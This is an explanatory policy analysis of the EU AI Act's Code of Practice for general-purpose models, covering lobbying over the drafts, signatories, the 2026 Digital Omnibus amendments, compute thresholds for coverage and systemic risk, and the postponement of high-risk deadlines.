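The first draft also required a company to give the AI Office the same report it used for its own decision. The chairs dropped this after some respondents warned that lawyers would start vetting internal research on risks. The worry is reasonable, but without the requirement the office cannot assume that it sees what the executives saw.

The final Code keeps some protections for whistleblowers, although Torchio and Goodger list the removal of whistleblower protection among the most notable changes in the text. The separate commitment is gone, but signatories still promise to tell staff about their whistleblower policy and not to retaliate against people who take concerns to the authorities. Article 87 of the Act also applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, whatever the Code contains.

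### How much the companies influenced the text

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, and its German counterpart LobbyControl published an investigation of the Code's drafting in April 2025. According to Torchio and Goodger's summary, it found that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission and to dedicated workshops. Hardly anyone disputes this, since the Commission announced the workshops itself, but people disagree about whether the access was justified and whether it changed the Code.

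The best argument for giving the companies a larger role in drafting the Code is that they know their models best and are the only ones that have to carry out the commitments. Their input could help avoid measures that engineers cannot implement and that would therefore protect nobody. But the companies also had the strongest interest in weak measures, and civil society groups had fewer chances to respond to them in person.

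The evidence that providers' objections moved the text in their favour is strongest for the second draft, because the chairs briefly explained most of the changes. They attributed the later deadline for model reports and the lighter publication rules directly to these objections. They said the limits on external assessment also responded to providers' concerns, but had to take account of opposite demands from others.

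These explanations do not show which mattered, the workshop discussions of the first draft or the 354 written submissions on it. A company could have raised the same objection in either. Some of the objections may also have been right.

Other changes went against the companies. Lobbyists responding to the March draft asked for external assessment to be optional, and encouraged only where a model posed additional risks, the provider lacked expertise and a qualified assessor was available. The final text made external assessment the default. It also set deadlines for incident reports, which the December draft did not. These changes suggest that the companies' access did not give them control over the text.

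The last four months are the hardest to judge. According to Torchio and Goodger, experts in the working groups said the process became markedly less transparent from about the third draft. The chairs had signed confidentiality declarations and may not disclose details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. Unlike the second draft, the final text does not explain what was changed. Within about three weeks, 26 companies signed the text and both the AI Office and the member states' representatives approved it. They had presumably made clear beforehand what they would accept, but the public record does not show who obtained what.

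Torchio and Goodger cite press reports from April 2025 that the Trump administration was also pressing Europe to abandon the Code. The Code was published anyway, and most large American developers signed it. Whether the pressure softened particular measures is unknown.

On this evidence, companies won permission to report later and publish less, and the drafters have said so. There is no comparable proof that lobbying removed a main safety duty, and the measure that companies resisted most openly ended up stronger than it was in December. Torchio and Goodger also describe "significant concessions" in the last few months, but consider the result an acceptable compromise.

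### What signing does

The Commission has said that its checks on signatories will focus on whether they keep their commitments under the Code, and it may count those commitments in a company's favour when it sets a fine. This makes signing attractive, but the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the Act. The Code's second draft already included the caveat that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

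A provider that does not sign will probably have to explain more about how it complies and answer more requests for information, but it avoids making commitments as specific as the Code's.

Suppose a model helps attackers shut down part of an electricity grid, and its provider reports this five days after learning of the model's role. If the provider has signed the Code, it has missed a two-day deadline that it accepted. The Commission can fine it only for breaking the Act, but the provider will find it hard to argue that five days was not "undue delay". A provider that has not signed can make that argument more easily because it never accepted the deadline, though the Commission would no doubt cite the Code as a sign of what is reasonable, and a court might agree.

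Meta is the best-known company to refuse to sign the Code. In July 2025 it said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. As of January 2026, neither Meta nor the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had signed.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The Act does not clearly allow this choice. Article 56(7) lets providers of models without systemic risk sign up only to the part on Article 53, which is the reverse of what xAI did. The Commission accepted the signature anyway, and in practice treats the Code's three chapters as separate codes. This was a good outcome for limiting catastrophic risk, since xAI took on the chapter that matters most for it and might otherwise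 have signed nothing.

### The 2026 change to Article 56(6)

The Digital Omnibus makes one amendment to Chapter V, which changes how a code gets its official status. Article 56(6) originally provided for two steps. First, the AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, assessed whether a code adequately covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. They published positive assessments of the Code on 1 August 2025. Second, the Commission could approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under the scrutiny of a committee of member states. The Commission never approved the Code this way.

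The amendment removed the second step, formal approval. The European Union explains in recital 41 of the amending law that this approval is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Code never carried that presumption, which the Act gives to harmonised standards.

The Act never defined "general validity", so it is harder to say what the Commission gave up. On a broad reading, the Code would have become the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had not signed it. The Commission could then have held Meta to the Code's external evaluations and reporting deadlines. On a narrow reading, general validity would have confirmed the Code's standing across the EU and changed little else. A company facing the broad reading would almost certainly have gone to court, and it would have had a fair argument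 that an implementing act cannot make a voluntary code compulsory.

The amendment also has a benefit for signatories. The original Act let providers rely on an "approved" code without making clear which of the two steps counted as approval, and at one point the Commission's own published answers pointed to the implementing act. Recital 41 now confirms that a positive assessment is enough. (It cites Article 54(2) for models with systemic risk, presumably a slip for Article 55(2).)

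The AI Office and the Board used to assess the code together. Now the Commission assesses it alone, though it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. If a future Commission wanted to accept a weaker code, the member states could object but would no longer share the decision.

The Commission still has one way to impose detailed rules on all model providers. Under Article 56(9), which the amendment did not change, it can set common rules by implementing act if no code is ready in time or if the existing one is inadequate. As long as it considers the Code adequate, it cannot use this power against providers that refuse to sign.

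So the change mostly removed an unused power of doubtful scope. No provider has to do less than before, and the Code's standing is, if anything, more secure. But companies have slightly less reason to sign, because one that prefers its own, looser way of complying no longer risks the Commission making the Code the only option.

### Revising the Code

The Act makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating reviews of the Code. The Commission expects a review at least every two years, so the first should come in 2027 at the latest. In early December 2026, the July 2025 text still appeared to be current, and there was no public sign that the office had started a new drafting round.

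Torchio and Goodger want the review to require interim model reports before release, restore the commitment on whistleblowers and add discrimination to the list of risks. The review could also relax the Code, for instance by bringing back the exemption for companies with their own experts. Companies would have to agree to sign a stricter version, and those that signed in 2025 could refuse or threaten to leave in order to bargain over it.

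## How guidance and compute thresholds decide who is covered

The duties in the AI Act apply only to companies that meet its definitions, and those companies have them whether or not they sign the Code. The Act's only compute figure is the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. The other figures that decide who is covered come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can add or remove companies by changing these figures, without rewording any of the duties.

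### Which models are general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and the wide range of tasks it can perform, but gives no way to measure either. The Commission decided it could not draw up a precise list of tasks. It chose instead an indicator under which a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but companies can estimate it fairly easily.

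The number comes from recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. The recital suggests that models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size and got figures from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The lowest figure belongs to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, which falls below the indicator even though it has almost four times as many parameters as the recital mentions.

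The April 2025 draft set a lower threshold, apparently 10^22, since Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* puts a third of it at around 3 × 10^21. The Commission explains that it came to see some of its earlier reference models as unrepresentative because they were academic or non-profit research projects. When the final version appeared, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met the new threshold and another 126 that might, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

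The indicator has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if its training used 10^24 FLOP, because its task is narrow. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold is general-purpose because it can competently do a wide range of tasks. In practice, someone at the Commission would have to notice such a model and argue that it qualifies.

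The Commission does not appear to have revised the Guidelines since July 2025, although it can amend or withdraw them at any time. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose models to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another. Both dates are probably mistakes, because the rule it describes is the 10^23 indicator from 2025, and the Commission's own pages showed no new version in spring 2026.

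### Counting the compute

For a large language model of the usual design, the Commission accepts a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training corrects the parameters afterwards. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about

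6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

or 3.6 times the threshold for systemic risk. A model of this size crosses the line after about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of the way through training. The Commission expects providers to make the estimate before the main training run starts.

The total should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 samples of synthetic training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. It does not have to count compute used for safety evaluations, failed experiments or training separate models that score the main model's answers.

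It also does not have to count the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. This is probably the most important exclusion, because a distilled model can gain much of the parent's ability while its own training compute stays well below 10^25.

Compute estimates may be off by up to 30% in either direction, as long as the provider honestly believes they are within that margin. A provider that reports 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, may have used more than 1.2 × 10^25. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported compute or find undisclosed training runs.

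### What counts as a new model

Developers update their models constantly, so the Commission had to decide when an update creates a new model. An update by the original provider essentially never does, because the Commission counts everything the provider does to a model after the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities as part of the same model's lifecycle.

This reading can make the law stricter. If a provider releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later trains it with another 3 × 10^24, the total crosses 10^25 and the provider has to notify the Commission. The provider also can't avoid the duties by calling each version a separate model.

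The same reading benefits companies with older models, because the Commission applies those models' transition period, which ends in August 2027, to their "entire lifecycle". A company that had a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 could therefore improve it greatly with later training and release the upgraded version in late 2026 without yet having to comply. Article 111(3) does not clearly require this, and the Commission could have treated a major upgrade as a new model. For such upgrades, its choice has much the same effect as a postponement.

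Other companies do not benefit in the same way. Clifford Chance (2025) concludes that the rules seem to apply to a third party's modification of an older model if the change is significant and made after 2 August 2025.

### Companies that modify another company's model

Under the Act's recitals, a company can turn an existing model into a new one by modifying it, but the Act does not specify how large the modification must be. The Commission considers whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change. A company that exceeds that amount becomes the provider of the modified model, with duties limited to the modification. If the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too.

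A third of the compute used to train the 400-billion-parameter model is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model used, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The table converts these compute figures into amounts of training data for the example model.

| Rule | Compute that makes the modifier a provider | Approximate training data |
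|---|---|---|
| Draft of April 2025 | 3 × 10^21 FLOP | 1.3 billion tokens |
| Final rule, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Final rule, original compute known | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 trillion tokens |

The draft would have covered fairly ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset). The final threshold for the example model is about 4,000 times higher and exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. A company that uses 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the example model therefore does not become a provider, although training a new model from scratch with the same compute would place it in the stricter tier. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

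The main weakness of the one-third rule is that a modification's compute has little to do with its danger. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP in this example, one five-thousandth of the threshold, and much less than that can be enough to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

The Commission holds those who make large changes to a model responsible because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such changes affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee smaller changes and cover them in its own risk assessment. That division of responsibility makes sense when customers can fine-tune a model only through the provider's interface. It makes less sense once the provider has published the weights, because the provider then has little power to stop the misuse it can foresee.

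The rule also leaves a gap just below the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more, the resulting model has used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The second company added less than a third of the original compute, so by the indicator it isn't a provider, and the first company's own model stayed below the threshold. Neither company is presumed to owe the duties in Article 55, though the Commission could still find the modification significant despite the indicator.

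### When a model counts as open-source

Providers of open-source models below the stricter tier are exempt from most of the documentation duties and need no EU representative. The Commission interprets the conditions for this exemption strictly. A licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users. A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for access, offers the model only on its own website alongside paid advertising, or collects users' personal data in exchange for access, unless the data is collected strictly for security. The provider may still sell optional support.

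A licence may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety or security, provided that the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. A provider can therefore ban weapons work without losing the exemption. It may also verify who is downloading the model.

Open models lose their exemption when they are classified as posing systemic risk, so the 10^25 threshold matters more for them than for closed models. If the Commission raised the threshold above a closed model's training compute, the provider would still have to document the model for the AI Office. The provider of an open model would need only a copyright policy and a summary of training content, and could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

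### The case of ESM3

The Guidelines' emphasis on language is awkward for biological models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. It comes in versions with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest for research, while the other two are available only through an interface with safety filters.

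The researchers divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier, including design and weaponisation, but they based this on the model's documentation and ran no experiments. They also acknowledge that other researchers think current biological tools add little to real-world risk.

Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Act's text can support either answer on whether ESM3 is covered. Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk, and Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model, names biological sequences as a type of input and output. But only a general-purpose model can legally have systemic risk, and the Act does not make clear whether a model qualifies as general-purpose if it performs many different tasks within protein science. They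 find that ESM3 does not qualify under the Guidelines, because it generates no human language and the Commission's examples of models outside the definition include those trained specifically to model "physical systems".

The study seems to contain an error about compute, however. It states that the smallest ESM3 was trained with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the Guidelines' indicator. With its figures of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the standard formula gives

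6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

That is about a fifteenth of the indicator. The version with 98 billion parameters, which is behind safety filters, probably has the higher figure and so probably passes the compute test. The downloadable model, which worries the researchers most, would fail it even if the Commission dropped the language requirement.

The Guidelines also give the Commission more discretion than the study suggests, because a model that fails the indicator can still be general-purpose. The Commission could decide that designing proteins, predicting their structure and annotating their function are distinct enough tasks, and then designate ESM3. It could also decide that they are all one specialty, just as forecasting rain and wind are both weather modelling. That reading is plausible given the word "general", but it would leave a dangerous specialist model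 outside the stricter tier. *AI Agents Under EU Law* makes the same point about frontier models in principle.

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies: designating ESM3 under a broad reading of the Act, revising the Guidelines, amending the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose, and using other laws such as export controls. They favour combining the first two because those are the quickest. Only an amendment would clearly close the gap, since a court could reject the broad reading. They are right that there is a gap, but most of it comes from the Act's original definition, which the Guidelines narrowed somewhat.

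### Designation and rebuttal

High training compute is one way for a model to enter the stricter tier, but under Article 51(1)(a) a model with high-impact capabilities belongs there whatever its compute. The Commission has not yet specified benchmarks for measuring those capabilities. Until it does, a provider has to notify the Commission only if its model meets a compute threshold. The provider of a very capable model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore be subject to the duties in Article 55 without having to notify the Commission of the model.

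Designation is meant to deal with such models. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of at most 60 independent experts. A provider whose model is designated for equivalent capabilities or impact has duties only once the Commission informs it. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission has had the power to designate models since August 2025, a year before it could impose fines.

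A provider above the threshold can try to rebut its classification by using benchmark results or forecasts to argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof. It cannot argue that its safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of fulfilling the duties. If the Commission accepts a provider's argument, it can still reverse its decision if the facts change.

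*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities should not be enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk, and that the model must also meet the Act's separate definition of that risk. Article 52(2) supports this reading because it lets a provider argue that its model "does not present" systemic risks. The Commission partly agrees, since it leaves open the possibility that a model with high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk. If the courts adopted the paper's reading, providers would have more grounds to contest classification.

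A more serious problem is that "most advanced" is relative. The Commission states that the term does not mean a fixed level of capability and expects the level to rise, so the definition can drift even if nobody changes the compute threshold. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2029, but by then its provider could argue that it is far behind the leading models and should leave the tier. To keep it there, the Commission would have to designate the model for its impact.

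### A fixed threshold in a changing field

As chips get cheaper, more developers cross the 10^25 compute threshold, including some whose models are well behind the best. Better methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach a given capability with less training compute. Pinsent Masons quotes a comment that many models are probably above the threshold already, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown that frontier capabilities are possible with less compute.

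Compute used when a model runs also complicates the thresholds. A model can perform better if it reasons for longer or produces many answers and selects the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the illustrative example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can use a lot of compute when it runs. The two figures fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold. None of the regimes the paper compares, including the revoked American order of 2023, imposes duties based on this kind of compute. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the AI Act's thresholds more generally as "unidimensional".

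Under the current text of Article 51(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. "Shall" makes this a duty, but the Commission judges when a change is necessary and has no deadline. Adding benchmarks would do more to address efficient models than any change to the compute threshold, because it could oblige their providers to notify the Commission.

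Governments have mostly pressed for a higher threshold. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted to raise it in July 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising it. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

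Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were expected to cross it within months. The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 51, and the official text as amended to 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

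The case for raising the threshold is that the AI Office could concentrate on the most capable models and companies well behind the frontier would save money. But a provider with a harmless model can already leave the tier by rebutting the presumption, so a higher threshold would mainly spare it from having to notify the Commission and make its case. The change would be much larger for a dangerous model that fell below the new threshold. At present, its provider must notify the Commission and has duties from the moment the model crosses the threshold. If the threshold were 10^26, the Commission would first have to find the 400-billion-parameter model, show that it was equivalent to the most advanced ones and designate it, possibly long after its release.

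## Why the dates for high-risk systems moved and those for models did not

The Digital Omnibus moved several of the Act's dates but did not change the compute threshold. It gave providers of high-risk systems an extra 12 to 16 months. Many companies and at least one government had wanted the duties on models delayed too, but the Omnibus did not delay them.

The Code was due on 2 May 2025 but was published on 10 July. This was a missed deadline rather than a postponement, because the duties still began on 2 August. Companies that planned to follow the Code therefore had 23 days to prepare instead of the three months planned under the Act.

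### The campaign for a pause

Governments took up the idea in early June 2025, at a meeting of telecoms ministers in Luxembourg. Poland, which then chaired the Council, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism that would postpone parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. The Czech deputy minister, Jan Kavalírek, went further and suggested a two-year delay for every part that did not yet apply, including the duties on models. Spain's minister, Óscar López, wanted simpler rules but no pause: "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks." Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, who would not rule out postponing some parts if standards and guidelines were late. Later that month, the Swedish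 prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, became the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025).

Companies followed with open letters. On 1 July a group of technology executives, founders and investors asked for a pause and pointed to the late Code (summarised in MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025)). The best-known letter came two days later from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the investment firm General Catalyst. The letter complained that the Code was not yet available and asked for a two-year "clock-stop" covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* listed 50 signatories, and the list has since grown to 58. Most, such as Airbus, Carrefour and Lufthansa,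 are better known for using AI than for selling models. Mistral and Black Forest Labs do make models, and Mistral later signed the Code.

The trade association CCIA Europe also asked for a pause. According to KFGO, it complained that "critical parts of the AI Act" were still missing weeks before the rules began. Civil society groups opposed a delay in the EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which they addressed to Virkkunen and two other commissioners on 9 July.

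### From refusal to proposal

The Commission publicly refused a delay on 4 July. "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period," its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, in the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). Regnier said that the dates were in the law and the Commission had to enforce it. The Code, however, was voluntary, and signatories could discuss when to commit to it. The Star's *Explainer-Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* (2025) reports that officials were considering the end of 2025 for this. Signatories were eventually promised good-faith treatment during the first year.

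The Commission's refusal to stop the clock did not rule out a delay. Only the Parliament and the Council could change the dates, so the Commission could truthfully refuse while it prepared a law to change them. In September Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told members of the Parliament that there would be no "overall moratorium", which left open a partial one. Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) reported this as another rejection. Denmark, which had taken over the Council presidency from Poland, kept pressing for a pause.

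Drafts leaked in early November, and the reports of them do not quite match. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act after pressure from big tech* (2025) reports that the Commission was considering a one-year grace period for companies that broke the rules on the highest-risk uses. *LEAKED* (2025), from the law firm CMS, mentions extra time only for marking AI-generated content. Either the newspaper and the law firm had seen different drafts, or the long delay for high-risk systems was added late.

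The proposal of 19 November 2025 tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains that, once the Commission decided these were ready, providers would have six months to comply for systems in listed areas and a year for systems in regulated products. The rules for listed areas would start by 2 December 2027 even if the support was not ready. Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* notes a six-month extension, to 2 February 2027, for marking the output of generative systems already on the market.

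On 26 March 2026, the Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a negotiating position that replaced the conditional start with fixed dates, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks. Critics saw it as giving in to Big Tech, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records the Parliament's final vote on 16 June as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the Council's adoption to 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun.

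Fixed dates help companies plan, but they also removed any chance of an earlier start for the listed areas. If the Commission had found the standards ready on 1 January 2027, the proposal would have brought those rules into force that July. Under the final law, they start in December regardless. But companies help write technical standards, and a start date that depended on the standards would have given some companies a reason to work slowly.

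### What moved

| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable marks, generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
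| Machine-readable marks, newer generative systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Commission's powers to investigate and fine model providers | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | None |

Each member state also got an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to have a regulatory sandbox running, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These sandboxes are supervised programmes in which companies can test AI systems.

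For some high-risk systems, the delay will last much longer than the table shows. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and this cut-off moved along with the start date. A company that launches a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Under the original dates, the tool would have had to comply from launch.

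Under the European Union's recital 39, a single unit sold before the cut-off exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption mainly benefits products that stay the same, because software that companies redesign often will lose it sooner.

The transition for older models is less generous in this respect, because it ends for all of them on 2 August 2027.

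### The argument from late standards

Supporters of the delay for high-risk systems relied on three premises:

1. companies cannot comply without technical standards;
2. the standards are late; and
3. applying the rules without them would cost more than waiting.

The first premise is too strong, because standards are voluntary and a provider can work directly from the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. A provider that does so takes on more legal risk, because it does not get the presumption of conformity and a regulator may disagree with its reading of the Act. A large company can more easily pay lawyers and engineers to manage that risk than a small one.

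Some manufacturers, though, could have had a safe product and found nobody to certify it. AI components in regulated products often need approval from an outside assessment body, and member states were late in setting up the arrangements for designating these bodies. In the listed areas, this affects only biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Providers of hiring or exam-scoring tools assess their own systems.

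The standards needed for the high-risk duties were running late. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a joint letter to the Commission, warned that most of them would not be finished in time. At the July 2025 briefing, Virkkunen said the standards would be ready the following month. A reporter challenged this and put the date at summer 2026, and Regnier replied only that "they will be ready when they will be ready". CEPA's *The Washington Effect* adds that several member states had not yet appointed the authorities meant to enforce the rules.

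Governments caused part of this lateness themselves. Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* reports a warning from CDT, the digital rights organisation, about a "vicious circle" in which talk of a pause leads member states to put off naming their authorities, which then becomes another reason for a pause. This argument does not make the postponement wrong, since punishing companies for a government's failure would be unfair, but it weakens the case for giving governments the same relief again.

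The standards' lateness also does not determine how long the delay should be. The same reporter noted that Virkkunen had told Politico that companies should have a year after the standards were final. If the standards had been final in August 2026, companies would have had until August 2027. The amendment gives them four months more in the listed areas.

The third premise has the least support. The European Commission estimated in the explanatory memorandum to its November 2025 proposal that all the changes together would save between 297 and 433 million euros. That is less than one euro per person in the EU, and the delay accounts for only part of it. The Commission did no impact assessment. It described the changes as technical and saw no alternatives that it could meaningfully test and compare.

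The staff paper that accompanied the proposal covered cost savings and other impacts, but the explanatory memorandum does not estimate what people might lose when a faulty hiring tool or exam-scoring system goes unregulated for another 16 months, so the published figures cover only the benefits of delay. Waiting may still have been better overall, because an orderly start with standards in place could protect people better than an early start in which companies have to guess what the rules require and the authorities do not yet exist.

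### Whether the argument fits models

In June 2025 the argument for delay applied to models about as well as it did to high-risk systems. The Code, which served the same purpose for models as the standards did for high-risk systems, was late. The Guidelines on which models and companies the duties cover were also missing, so a company could be unsure whether it had any duties two months before they took effect.

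Both documents came out in July, so the second premise was still true but mattered much less. Developers had only three weeks before the duties began, a short time to set up external evaluations or incident reporting. But the drafts had been public since November 2024, and many of the leading developers already tested their models for dangerous capabilities, so they mostly had to adapt existing work.

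The Act also gave model providers, but not providers of high-risk systems, a year in which their duties applied without fines. A company that needed until the autumn of 2025 to carry out its commitments therefore risked little. This dealt with a late document better than postponing the duties would have, because the AI Office could already ask questions and a provider that did nothing was still breaking the law.

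The argument was therefore fair for models in early July 2025 but mostly no longer held by the end of the month. When the Commission made its proposal in November, the Code had been in use for more than three months, but standards for high-risk systems were still missing.

Meta continued to ask for a delay anyway. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a two-page lobbying paper, called for a pause of the whole framework, including the rules on models, until at least August 2028. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) shows that Facebook Germany sent it to the German digital ministry on 26 March 2026, the day the Parliament voted on its position. Unlike the letters of 2025, the paper did not mention missing standards. It asked for time for a "competitiveness-driven review" and for legal certainty. A pause on these grounds would have allowed time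 to reconsider the rules before companies had to follow them.

### Why the model dates stayed

The amending law gives reasons for the dates it changed but not for those it left alone, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Several are plausible, and they can be tested against two facts. First, the duties on models had already begun when the Commission made its proposal in November 2025. Second, the Commission's power to fine had not yet begun. It was due to start on the same date as the original deadline for the listed high-risk systems, and the EU could have moved both in the same article.

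The duties for general-purpose models were already in force, which explains well why the EU did not postpone them. Legislatures find it easier to move a future date than to suspend a rule that companies are already following, and a suspension would have disadvantaged companies that had spent money on complying. This does not explain why the EU also left the start date for fines unchanged. It could have kept the duties and given providers another year without fines, much as the leaked drafts would have done for the marking of AI-generated content.

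The recitals justify the new dates for high-risk systems by the lack of standards, guidance and national authorities. The dates for models did not move because the Code meant that model providers had no comparable gap by then. Arba Kokalari, who later helped lead the Parliament's negotiations, had made the same distinction in 2025, wanting to stop the clock for "certain parts" of the Act if standards were not ready (quoted in Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act*).

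How enforcement is divided between the Commission and the member states probably mattered nearly as much. The high-risk rules depend mostly on national authorities, and several governments had missed their deadlines. Those governments vote in the Council, so they were deciding whether to grant themselves more time. Only the Commission enforces the rules on models. To ask for a delay, it would have had to say that its own office was not ready, in the same proposal that gave that office more systems to supervise.

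The number of affected companies also helps explain the difference, but less. High-risk rules apply to employers, banks, schools and manufacturers in every member state, while at most a few dozen companies have a large stake in the rules on models. National governments find it hard to ignore a broad group of domestic firms. But the EU AI Champions Initiative asked in its letter for relief on models too, and the few companies concerned include some of the richest in the world. If pressure from companies alone had decided the matter, Meta's size and lobbying budget should have counted for more.

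American pressure may well have encouraged the Commission to reopen the Act, but it is a poor explanation for why the dates for high-risk systems moved and those for models did not. A senior EU official told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act. But most of the leading model developers are American, so the duties on models would have been an obvious place to start if the aim had been to please Washington.

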